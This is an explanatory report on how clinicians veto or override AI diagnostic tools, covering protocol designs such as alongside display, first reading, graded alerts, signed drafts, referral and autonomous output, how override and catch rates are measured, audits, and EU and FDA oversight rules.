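# Clinician overrides of AI diagnostic tools: how the protocols work and whether they are used

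## What it means to override a diagnostic tool

An AI diagnostic tool takes in data about a patient, such as a scan, a run of vital signs or a clinician's notes, and produces a finding, a risk score or advice. Hospitals rarely act on that output until a clinician has reviewed or approved it, an arrangement called "human in the loop". *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes one exception, an eye-screening system that detects diabetic damage to the retina with no specialist checking the result on the spot.

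Under a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the clinician has a veto, which is the power to stop the tool's output from taking effect, even if they never use it. An override is a final decision that differs from the tool's output.

### Image readers, risk alerts and language models

Most of the tools on the market read images. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counts 1,430 AI-enabled devices authorized by the FDA by the end of 2025, and radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorizations from 2023 to 2025. Authorization allows a device to be sold, but it is little guide to how many hospitals use it. Detection software highlights suspicious areas of an image, such as a possible lung nodule. Most of the computer-aided devices that reached the US market between 1998 and 2016 did this, according to *Artificial Intelligence-based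 Software*, a handbook chapter from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. Triage software, which the FDA's *Product Classification* database lists separately, picks out urgent scans so that a specialist reads them sooner. Rejecting a triage flag mostly changes which patients wait, whereas rejecting a highlighted nodule changes a diagnosis.

Risk alert software uses the patient record to compute the chance of a condition such as sepsis, and sends a warning when that chance crosses a threshold. Often there is nothing to reject on screen, and the clinician overrides the alert by continuing without acting on it. Toro-Tobon notes that hospitals often build these risk scores themselves and that the scores often escape regulation, whereas radiology AI counts as medical device software.

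Language models are the newest diagnostic tools, and those used in primary care are often general-purpose products that no medical regulator has cleared. In one approach, the clinician writes notes and a care plan, and the model then points out what looks wrong or missing. The clinician therefore decides on a plan before seeing the model's output, and overrides the model by leaving that plan unchanged.

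### One chest X-ray, from output to signed report

*A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* (Jorg, Halfmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a pathway built at the university hospital in Mainz, Germany, in which the points of decision are easy to see. The hospital's image archive receives the chest X-ray and forwards it to a commercial AI tool. About five minutes after the examination, the tool returns its findings, each with a position in the lung and a probability of high, medium or low. Software writes them into a report template before the radiologist opens it. In one published example, the template shows a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) in the left lower field, with medium probability.

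The radiologist now looks at the film and clicks "reject AI finding" to delete a finding or "add to final report" to keep it. Before keeping a finding, the radiologist can move it, change its probability or grade its severity. The radiologist can also enter anything the tool missed. Once the report is released, the doctors who ordered the X-ray can read it.

So a single X-ray can require several small decisions. The Mainz tool returned 294 findings on 60 X-rays, almost five per X-ray. Three trainee radiologists, using the pre-filled template under no particular time pressure, took 67 seconds on average to finish a report, or less than 14 seconds per finding.

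An override can be less effective if other clinicians see the AI's findings before a radiologist reviews them. Jorg and colleagues describe tools that send findings straight into the image archive, where every user can open them. A referring doctor without radiology training may then see a false lung nodule and treat the patient for it before a radiologist has rejected the finding.

Hospitals that want to study overrides have to record them. IHE, an international group that works on how medical systems exchange data, has a trial standard for this, *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025). It classifies each finding as accepted, modified, rejected, added, "unable to assess" or "unassessed". A modification amounts to an override when it changes the diagnosis, for instance by moving an effusion to the other lung, but hardly counts as one when it only adds a severity grade. In AIRA's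 scheme for monitoring a tool's performance, the reviewer documents the incorrect findings, and every other finding automatically counts as accepted. The record can therefore be the same for a finding that the reviewer checked and agreed with and one that nobody looked at.

### Holding a veto and being able to use it

The trainees in Mainz could veto every line in the template, but having a veto doesn't guarantee that a clinician can use it. Toro-Tobon describes a case that shows why. A specialist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but the AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. If the specialist goes along with the tool, the patient may receive unnecessary care. If the specialist overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify skipping the biopsy, and they face liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis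 if the tool turns out to be right. Either choice can harm the patient, but overriding the tool places a greater burden on the clinician.

Duke Health's *Comment* summarizes a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, which names four things a clinician needs before a veto protects anyone: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. According to *Beyond Automation*, a process without such conditions can formally have a human in the loop and still be led by the machine. Time may be the scarcest of the four. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports the scholar Price's argument that rushed care leaves little room for careful oversight, and that the rush is worst in settings with the least money.

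Even a clinician with all four can use the veto badly. Using it well means rejecting the wrong outputs and accepting the rest, so this report must explain how a tool goes wrong.

### How often a tool is wrong

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 have a disease. A diagnostic tool that gives a yes-or-no result flags 45 of the 50 and misses 5, so its sensitivity, the share of sick people it flags, is 90%. It clears 855 of the 950 healthy people and flags the other 95, so its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, is also 90%. These values are realistic, since the retinal system in Sánchez's review reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

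The clinician has to judge each flag without knowing who is sick. Of the 140 flags, 45 are true, so the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is only 32%. A clinician who rejects two out of three flags may therefore be right to do so. The predictive value is even lower when the disease is rarer. If 10 people in 1,000 are sick, the same tool produces 9 true flags and 99 false ones, a predictive value of 8%.

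Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. In the first group, a tool that cleared everyone would be right 95% of the time and miss everyone with the condition. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of bone marrow samples. The diagnosis of myeloma, a blood cancer, depends on plasma cells, which may be 1 to 15% of the cells on the slide, so a classifier can score well by getting the other cells right.

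### Four outcomes and two rates

The tool is right or wrong, and the clinician accepts or rejects. That gives four outcomes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, who studied people pricing used cars with AI advice, use names that carry over to medicine:

- a right output accepted is correct adherence;
- a right output rejected is detrimental overriding;
- a wrong output accepted is detrimental adherence;
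- a wrong output rejected is corrective overriding.

Other researchers call accepting wrong advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the terms this way.

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that clinicians reject. The mistaken override rate is the share of right outputs that they reject. Right outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones, so the same percentage represents many more outputs in the mistaken override rate than in the catch rate. In the group of 1,000 patients, the tool was wrong 100 times (95 false alarms and 5 misses) and right 900 times.

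Now give those 1,000 outputs to two clinicians. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Right output accepted | 880 | 810 |
| Right output rejected | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong output accepted | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong output rejected | 80 | 10 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| Mistaken override rate | 2.2% | 10% |
| Wrong final decisions | 40 | 180 |

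Both clinicians override one output in ten, so a hospital dashboard that tracked only the override rate would show no difference between them. Clinician A is vigilant and cuts the tool's 100 errors to 40, while Clinician B is stubborn and raises them to 180. B's catch rate equals B's mistaken override rate, as would happen on average if B rejected outputs at random.

The override rate also moves when the clinician does not. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *m* the mistaken override rate, then

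override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *m*.

Clinician A's override rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.022, or 10%. If the tool erred twice as often and A's habits stayed the same, the rate would rise to about 18%. A falling override rate might therefore mean that clinicians have stopped checking the tool's output, or that the vendor has improved the tool.

The table assumes a yes-or-no question, where rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one. When a tool names one diagnosis out of dozens, a clinician can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one. Acceptance is also hard to interpret, because a clinician who would have reached the same conclusion anyway has not relied on the tool. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts only the cases in which the person's first decision differed from the AI's. Where the data contain no first decision, the study estimates the room for change from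 a control group that worked without AI.

### Automation bias, automation neglect and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less scrutiny than it needs. Gitau considers it most dangerous when the clinician is short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative, and finds all three conditions in laboratories where bone marrow is examined. Automation neglect is the opposite tendency, giving the machine's suggestion less weight than its accuracy warrants. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) defines both by how much weight a radiologist gives the AI's information when combining it with their own. Too much weight is bias, and too little is neglect. By this definition, a radiologist can accept most of a tool's outputs and still neglect it, if its accuracy warrants even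 more weight.

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts unread after too many unhelpful ones. It grows out of a low predictive value, and it can make the catch rate and the mistaken override rate look misleadingly good. Suppose a tired clinician dismisses all 140 flags in the invented group and accepts every all-clear. The clinician rejects 95 of the tool's 100 wrong outputs, a catch rate of 95%, and only 45 of its 900 right ones, a mistaken override rate of 5%. Wrong final decisions fall from 100 to 50, but those 50 include every sick patient in the group. Studies of overrides therefore need to count rejected false alarms separately from corrected misses and measure how each kind of error affects patients.

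### What each kind of evidence can measure

All of these rates depend on knowing which outputs were wrong, and often nobody knows for certain. Agarwal and colleagues point out that most chest conditions have no definitive test, so they used the pooled judgment of five experienced chest radiologists as their standard. Gitau warns that pooling can erase information, because a majority vote turns experts' disagreement over a borderline cell into a firm label, and a reading counted as an "error" against that label may be reasonable.

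Experiments are best for directly measuring how often clinicians catch a tool's wrong outputs and how often they mistakenly override its correct ones. Researchers choose old cases with a settled answer, and they can plant wrong outputs among the right ones and have the same clinician read cases with and without the tool. However, no patient depends on the result, and wrong outputs may be far more common than in practice.

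Hospital and screening records show what clinicians do with large numbers of real patients, but they confirm the diagnosis for only some of those patients. If a doctor dismisses a flag and orders no biopsy, the record may never show whether the flag was right. Economists call this the selective labels problem. It is serious for override research because the decision to accept or dismiss a flag also determines who gets the test.

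Randomized trials compare patients whose clinicians had the tool with patients whose clinicians did not. A Swedish mammography trial of more than 100,000 women, for example, counted the cancers found between screening rounds. Such trials measure the tool's net effect on care, but that alone cannot show whether overrides helped. Trials in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics study language models in primary care, where specialists are few. Interviews record the reasons clinicians give for accepting or rejecting an output. They cannot measure how often clinicians accept wrong outputs, because clinicians usually do not know when they have done so.

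## How veto and override protocols are designed

Every override protocol determines when the clinician sees the tool's output and what happens to the patient if the clinician does nothing. Most protocols follow one of six designs, and hospitals can combine them. The designs also differ in how much work it takes to reject the tool's output. Apart from the Mainz team's timings, published protocols rarely include the number of clicks or seconds required, so a hospital usually has to work this out from the steps.

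### Output shown alongside the case

In the simplest design, the clinician sees the case and the tool's output together. ChestView US, chest X-ray software from the French company Gleamer, works this way. According to the FDA's (2025) clearance summary, the software receives each X-ray from the hospital's image archive and returns a copy with boxes around suspicious areas. Each box has one of four labels, such as "nodule". A solid line means the software's confidence passed a strict threshold, and a dotted line means it passed only a looser one. If the software can't process an X-ray, the copy shows the words "OUT OF SCOPE" and the reason.

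A radiologist or emergency physician reads the original image with the annotated copy available, then writes the report, which contains only what the physician puts in it. The summary describes no button for accepting or rejecting a box, so the physician overrides a finding by leaving it out of the report, without clicking anything. The override leaves no separate record, and the annotated copy stays in the archive with the rejected box unless the hospital adds a step to remove it.

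The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft for British hospitals, calls for the AI result to reach the archive before anyone starts reading the scan. The software sends a message when it finishes its analysis, and the scan then joins the radiologist's worklist. Radiologists don't have to reopen a report because a result arrived late, but they also have the AI output in front of them from their first look at the scan.

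The draft recommends the opposite order for trainees, who should form their own interpretation before seeing any AI output. This is easiest if the viewer can switch the AI's marks off and on. ChestView's boxes are part of the image, and the draft warns that trainees can't "unsee" such marks.

### Independent first reading

The FDA (2023) cleared VisiRad XR, software that marks possible lung nodules and masses on chest X-rays, as an aid for use only after the physician has made an initial interpretation. The annotated copy appears behind the original on the screen, so the physician sees the unmarked X-ray first. The clearance summary does not describe a lock that hides the copy until the physician has recorded a finding, so the protocol relies on the physician to follow this order.

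VisiRad returns a result for every X-ray, even when the result matches what the physician saw. When the manufacturer tested the software alone, the software placed an average of 1.5 false marks per image. Physicians who follow the instructions can therefore expect to dismiss one or two marks on many X-rays.

Other software shows its output only when it disagrees with the clinician, so the clinician must record a reading first. According to Oxipit's *Improve Diagnostic Quality*, Oxipit Quality analyzes radiologists' final reports together with the images in near-real time to find reporting errors. A "safety net" in German breast screening acts earlier. It alerts a radiologist who has just called a mammogram normal if the software rates it highly suspicious.

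With all three tools, the clinician's first reading stands unless they change it, so rejecting the tool's output takes a second look and perhaps a click. Making the first reading is the larger burden. A radiologist has to write a report anyway, but a clinician in a busy clinic may have to record a diagnosis earlier than they otherwise would.

In some protocols, the first reader can disagree with the software but can't dismiss its result alone. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) registers EDITH, a British breast-screening trial planned for 660,000 women. In one arm, an expert reads the mammogram first and the software replaces the second human reader. If they disagree about recalling the woman for tests, another expert or a panel decides, so each disagreement requires at least one more human reading.

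### Graded alerts

Graded alerts are harder to ignore when the software estimates a greater danger. A mild concern might put a colored mark in the patient's record. A more serious one might offer a message that the clinician can open or leave, and the most serious might block the next screen until the clinician acknowledges the warning. AI Consult, a language-model tool tested in Kenyan clinics, grades its output green, yellow or red.

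Below the top grade, the clinician overrides an alert by carrying on, with no extra step. At the top grade, overriding takes at least a click and the time to read the message. A protocol that requires only acknowledgment, not agreement, lets the clinician close the window and keep the original plan. The log then records that the alert was on the screen, but not whether the clinician considered it.

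The hospital must choose which alerts block the screen. In the previous section's invented group of 1,000 patients, 95 of the tool's 140 flags were false. If each acknowledgment takes 20 seconds, blocking on every flag takes clinicians 47 minutes, and two thirds of the interruptions concern healthy people. Blocking on only the 40 most confident flags reduces this to 13 minutes, but any sick patient among the other 100 gets only the quiet mark.

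When software detects a possible brain hemorrhage on a scan no one has read, the Royal College of Radiologists prefers, in its consultation draft, that the alert move the scan up the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist then decides whether to send a critical alert to the treating team, and can reject the software's warning before the team acts on it.

Clinicians can also misread the absence of an alert. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, includes an illustrative case in which a hospital triages head scans with software that isn't approved for children. A radiographer scans a child with a brain hemorrhage and notices the abnormality, but assumes the software will flag it. The software produces no output, so there is nothing to override, and the report comes hours late. A notice like ChestView's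 "OUT OF SCOPE" could have shown staff that the software had not assessed the scan.

### A draft that needs a signature

In this design, the tool writes part of the report or care plan, and the draft has no effect until a clinician signs it. The Mainz chest X-ray template works this way, as do experimental systems in which an AI interviews the patient and a physician later approves its plan.

Professional bodies favor some version of this step. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the college's council approved in 2026, advises against communicating or permanently storing AI output until a qualified user has worked it into the report. *Recognising Errors in Radiology AI Implementation* argues that radiologists need to edit or confirm results in their reporting software and store the final version in the archive.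 The British consultation draft requires radiologists to verify reports written by language models.

If nobody signs, the patient waits, but no wrong finding goes out. Once the clinician opens the draft, a second default applies, which depends on the software. In Mainz the radiologist clicks once to keep a finding and once to reject it, so the two choices take about the same effort. When the draft is written in prose, one signature accepts every sentence, but a rejection requires the clinician to find the wrong sentence, delete it and fix whatever depended on it.

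An AI's draft is harder to correct when it comes at the end of a chain of steps. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) describes systems that generate hypotheses, suggest tests and propose a plan in sequence. An early error can lead to a plan that reads coherently but is clinically wrong. A clinician who signs off only at the end approves decisions they never saw separately, which is a reason to ask for approval at intermediate steps too.

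### Referral of uncertain cases

A tool can also settle only the cases where it has high confidence and refer the rest to people. Gitau argues for tools that abstain like this, giving the example of a bone marrow cell that a model rates 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be another type. Most software would report "plasma cell" and leave out the uncertainty, while a tool with a confidence threshold would send the cell to a pathologist.

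ChestLink, also from Oxipit, applies the idea to chest X-rays. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* says that the software reports and signs off confirmed normal X-rays automatically. Radiologists read all the others, even when the software rates an abnormality as highly likely. The software sends them these X-rays in order of priority, with overlays and labels for up to 75 kinds of finding.

For the referred X-rays, the radiologist has the same veto as with any output shown alongside the case. For the others, the hospital exercises control by choosing the threshold in advance. Oxipit says deployment starts with an analysis of the hospital's past X-rays and reports, perhaps a couple of years' worth, to estimate what share of the normal X-rays the software can identify with high certainty. The hospital can inspect that evidence before it lets any report go out unread.

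A less extreme version has people read every mammogram and uses the software's score to decide how many. In EDITH's other AI arm, the software scores each mammogram first, and the experts can see the result. One expert reads each low-scoring mammogram, and two read each high-scoring one. Disagreements over recall go to arbitration, as do all mammograms with a very high score, so the initial readers can't dismiss those by themselves. If the software can't read the images, for instance because of breast implants, two experts read them as usual.

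### Autonomous output

In the sixth design, the output takes effect with no veto on the individual case. This design applies to the X-rays that ChestLink clears and to eye-screening systems such as the one in Sánchez's review. ChestLink is certified in Class IIb, a European category for medium-to-high-risk devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that the company Vara received European certification in September 2026 for autonomous reports on normal breast screens. The certification covers 32 countries and does not require a radiologist to review those reports directly.

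When an AI tool reports a case alone, its report is final by default. To overturn it, someone must notice a problem afterwards, reopen the case and contact the patient, but no clinician has the case on their list. According to HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement*, ChestLink gives hospitals an analytics page with daily summaries of the cases it reported alone. A radiologist can use the summaries to check a sample, but by then the report may already have affected the patient's care.

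A hospital can instead supervise a tool before letting it work autonomously. HospiMedica reports that ChestLink ran under supervision at several pilot sites for more than a year before certification and processed over 500,000 X-rays. During such a period, radiologists can still stop individual reports, and their corrections help the hospital judge whether it can safely remove that veto.

The American College of Radiology recommends that only people who can accurately judge an AI tool's output should use it, and defines a qualified user as a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without AI. This definition helps ensure that users can tell when to override the tool, but it also excludes clinics where nobody can read the images, which have the most to gain from an autonomous tool.

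### One disputed nodule under three designs

In a hypothetical case, a 60-year-old man with a cough has a chest X-ray, and the software marks a 9-millimeter nodule in the lower right lung. The radiologist thinks the spot is the shadow of a nipple, which can look like a nodule.

When an AI tool shows its output alongside the case, the radiologist can override it with a few seconds of thought and no extra clicks. For example, a radiologist might open an X-ray, see a dotted box marked "nodule", examine the spot on the original and report no nodule. A ward doctor who later opens the annotated copy will find a box that the report doesn't mention, so the radiologist may add a sentence explaining that it marks a nipple shadow.

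With independent first reading, the radiologist records a finding, such as "no nodule", before seeing the software's result. If the two readings differ, the software shows its mark on the image, and the radiologist looks again and either keeps or changes the original reading. The record shows which they chose. This takes longer, but it gives the hospital a first reading that the software could not have influenced.

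When the radiologist opens a draft report to sign, it already mentions the nodule and recommends a CT scan. The radiologist can remove the finding with one click in a template like the one in Mainz. In a prose draft, the radiologist has to delete the finding, the recommendation and any mention in the summary. If one of them stays in, the signed report contradicts itself and the patient may have a scan that the radiologist didn't think necessary.

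The hospital's choice of design matters most when a tired radiologist gives the software's finding no real thought, because the default then determines which mistake the radiologist makes. If the output appears alongside the case, a nodule the software flags stays out of the report unless the radiologist writes it in. With independent first reading, a quick click on "keep" also leaves it out. With the prose draft, a quick signature leaves it in. The draft therefore produces a false alarm if the spot is a nipple shadow, while the other two designs produce a miss if it is an early cancer.

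### Reasons, second opinions and logs

Hospitals can add further steps to any of these designs, such as requiring the clinician to pick a reason from a menu or type one. Many protocols would naturally ask for a reason only when the clinician overrides the tool, as the thyroid specialist in Toro-Tobon's example must do. Accepting the output is then quicker than overriding it, even when the output is wrong. Gitau proposes that clinicians also document their confirmation of an AI recommendation before it enters the medical record, and that the interface make disagreement easy. Asking for a short reason in both cases would make accepting and overriding take similar effort, although it would slow down every case.

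Escalation to a second clinician suits disagreements with serious consequences, as in EDITH's arbitration. The protocol has to specify who decides. IHE's trial standard for recording AI results allows several people to assess the same finding but makes one of them responsible for the outcome. When a second clinician reviews the finding later, that clinician's name replaces the first clinician's. If two people assess it at the same time and disagree, the standard doesn't specify whose assessment counts, so each hospital needs its own rule.

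Suppose an AI tool reports three findings on a scan, and the radiologist accepts one, corrects one, rejects one and adds a fourth that the tool missed. Under the IHE standard, the software creates a new result with the accepted, corrected and added findings. It hides the original result, including the box marking the rejected finding, from everyday clinical view but keeps it for staff who review quality. A separate audit log records what happened to each finding.

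IHE doesn't grade how serious a rejection is, so a false cancer finding can look the same in the log as a trivial one. If the tool's findings are part of a picture or a PDF, the radiologist can accept or reject only the whole file. If a picture has three boxes and one is wrong, the log therefore can't record that the radiologist agreed with the other two.

### Reviewing disagreements

Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports on a European Congress of Radiology session about a pilot project that would let radiologists reject an AI finding from within their image viewer. Sergey Morozov, an AI consultant, told the session that someone also had to check what radiologists were rejecting.

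In its monitoring guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists sets out such a review for software that detects pneumothorax, or air around the lung. It begins in shadow mode, with the AI results hidden from clinicians. Staff compare the software's results with the radiologists' reports, and an expert settles the discrepancies. The hospital then calculates

enhanced detection rate = extra true cases found by the AI ÷ all confirmed cases.

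If the audit confirms 50 cases and the software flagged 4 that the original reports missed, the rate is 8%. Staff repeat the audit once the software is live. In the guidance's example, the disagreement rate rises from 3% to 8% between two audits. This could prompt a targeted review and closer monitoring until the department understands the cause.

An audit that reviews only cases where the software and the radiologist's report differ can't find the errors they share. If both miss a pneumothorax, the audit counts the case as a true negative. The same happens when a radiologist wrongly accepts the software's all-clear, which is the failure a veto should prevent. To find these errors, a hospital would also need to re-read a random sample of cases where the software and the report agree.

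Some people at the session worried that a recorded disagreement with the AI could count against the radiologist. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist, replied that trends matter more than single cases. In his view, if the whole department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the problem is the AI, but if one radiologist is always alone in disagreeing, the problem may be that radiologist. The second inference is weaker, because the lone dissenter may be the only one who checks the output carefully. The American College of Radiology suggests that practices may track how often users override or modify results, to find tools that perform badly or users who need support, but both purposes require someone to establish whether the user or the tool was right.

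Training can make justified overrides easier. The British monitoring guidance recommends that staff practice overriding wrong results on simulated cases.

### Stopping the tool for everyone

A case-level veto lets a clinician stop one output for one patient, while a system-level veto stops or restricts the tool for every patient at a site. The American College of Radiology gives the system-level veto to a governance group, which oversees each tool from selection to retirement. The group needs at least one physician who is a qualified user. The clinician who proposes a tool may not sit on the group, and the college does not expect a manufacturer to take part in discussions about deploying its own product.

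The British monitoring guidance shows why a hospital needs both kinds of veto. At one site, a routine upgrade to the mammography system changed the look of the images, and the breast-screening AI's recall rate tripled to nearly half of all mammograms. Radiologists could have rejected the false flags one at a time, but that would not have stopped new ones. Recalibrating the AI's threshold for the new images brought the rate back to normal.

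A system-level veto can also be partial. In the guidance's head-scan case, the hospital kept the triage software for adults and moved every child's head scan to the top of the reading list. A hospital could instead return a tool to shadow mode while investigating. The guidance lists temporary suspension as one possible response to a rise in disagreements and lets each hospital set the exact trigger.

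The protocol should name someone on duty who can switch the tool off, because a committee that meets once a month can't act quickly enough when the tool fails. It should also name who will do the tool's work while it is off. ChestLink's makers estimate that it may automate 15 to 40% of daily chest X-ray reporting. At that rate, switching it off in a department that takes 400 chest X-rays a day would return 60 to 160 of them to the radiologists. If the hospital has already cut the staff who used to read them, it may hesitate to use its veto even when it has good reason to.

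## What laws and regulators require

The main legal texts on diagnostic AI require that clinicians be able to reject a tool's output. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the FDA's guidance on decision-support software requires a hospital to show that clinicians do so, or that their rejections are correct. The EU's requirements are more detailed, but they won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

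### What the maker of a tool must provide

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. A diagnostic tool falls into this class if it is a medical device that an independent body has to assess before sale. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the rules on human oversight as amended in July 2026. Makers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able to:

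- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

If chest X-ray software marks a nipple shadow as a nodule, the radiologist can disregard the mark by leaving it out of the report. The maker can help radiologists understand the software's limits by publishing how many false marks it places per image, and help them interpret its output by explaining what a dotted box means. An administrator can stop the software by disconnecting it from the image archive. Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", not these specific features. The maker can build a safeguard into the software or specify one for the hospital to put in place.

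Awareness of automation bias is harder to design for. A maker can warn about it on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour, and a radiologist who knows about the bias may still give in to it. The clause also covers only over-reliance, so it doesn't apply to a radiologist who dismisses most of the tool's correct flags.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to review each output of a diagnostic tool. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Oversight of a diagnostic tool only has to suit the tool's risks, autonomy and context, so an autonomous tool such as ChestLink might comply if hospital staff can monitor and stop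 it.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that oversight must catch or describe how to measure that share. A regulator could still argue that oversight isn't effective if it misses most errors.

### What the hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use a high-risk system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Articles 14 and 26 together cover three of the four things that van de Sande and colleagues say a clinician needs: knowledge, authority and a practical way to intervene. They don't mention the fourth, time, unless "support" includes it.

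The hospital must follow the maker's instructions when using and monitoring the tool. If it has reason to think the tool may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must tell the authorities and the maker or distributor. It must also suspend use, which makes the system-level veto a legal duty in that situation.

The hospital must also keep the tool's automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months. These logs may contain little about overrides. For example, rejecting a ChestView box leaves no separate record.

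A hospital could meet all these duties even if its radiologists performed like Clinician B, who caught only 10% of the tool's wrong outputs in the invented example. The radiologists would have training and authority, and the logs would be complete, but nobody would know what share of the tool's errors the radiologists caught.

Makers could close some of this gap through their instructions. If the instructions required hospitals to re-read a sample of accepted outputs every three months, Article 26 would oblige hospitals to do it. Makers must also monitor their tools after sale. The Commission once had the power to impose a standard template for their monitoring plans, and that template could have required override data. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, removed that power so that makers could tailor monitoring to their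 own organizations. The Commission must instead publish a voluntary template by September 2027.

### When the European duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind the makers or users of medical devices. The July amendments postponed the start date for these products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council explain that the technical standards for compliance and the national authorities that would supervise it were late. They concluded that keeping the old timetable would have raised costs too much.

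A maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the start date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A private hospital could therefore install a 2027 model in 2030 and have no duty under Article 26 to assign trained overseers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes, and this deadline may apply to tools made for public hospitals.

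A weaker duty, on training, has applied since February 2025. The AI Act originally required organizations that use AI to ensure their staff's "AI literacy". Under the amended text, they need only take measures to support it, and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Lawmakers made this change to reduce the compliance burden, especially on smaller companies. A hospital may now be able to comply by running a suitable course, even if some of the radiologists who attend still can't recognize the tool's typical errors.

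### The dispute over medical devices

The duties could change again before 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where makers can rely on product law instead of parts of the AI Act because the product law protects people at least as well. The Commission may limit Article 14 this way, but not Article 26.

The European Parliament is also considering a larger change. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament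 would vote in December. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organizations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

Parliament had already tried to move medical devices out of the AI Act's direct requirements during the negotiations over the July amendments. The industry association MedTech Europe describes the aim as a single route to compliance for medical technology. Member states rejected the move. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations omnibus on AI* (2026) argued that it would largely exempt the affected sectors from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future and fragment the law. However, Team-NB, which represents the bodies that assess medical devices, holds in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that developers would have faced the same requirements under device law.

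The treatment of machinery supports part of each argument. Lawmakers moved machinery in July 2026 and told the Commission to write the substance of Article 14 into machinery law by August 2028. That fits Team-NB's account of what developers would face. But the provisions to be carried over do not include Article 26. If medical devices moved on the same terms, makers would still have to design tools that clinicians can override, but the AI Act could stop requiring hospitals to assign trained people with the authority to override them.

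### The American test of independent review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, interprets the four conditions that such software must meet:

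- it does not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as a heart tracing;
- it displays, analyzes or prints medical information;
- it supports a health professional's decisions or gives that professional recommendations;
- its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

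Most AI diagnostic tools on the market analyze medical images, which disqualifies them from the exemption. Software that looks for lung nodules, for example, counts as a device even if it explains its findings well. A language model that reads a doctor's notes and lists possible diagnoses could qualify for the exemption.

For software to meet the condition on independent review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling describe the intended users and patients, the data it needs, and how its developers built and tested the algorithm. The output should also identify gaps in the individual patient's data. For instance, a doctor who sees a suggestion of pneumonia could learn that the record contained no oxygen reading and give the suggestion less weight.

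This condition concerns what the developer intends the software to let doctors do. The developer doesn't have to show that doctors read the explanation, or that those who read it catch more errors. The guidance suggests that some developers may need usability tests to check whether their design allows independent review. Such a test could show that doctors understand the explanation without showing how often they reject a wrong recommendation. The guidance is nonbinding, so developers can meet the statute in other ways.

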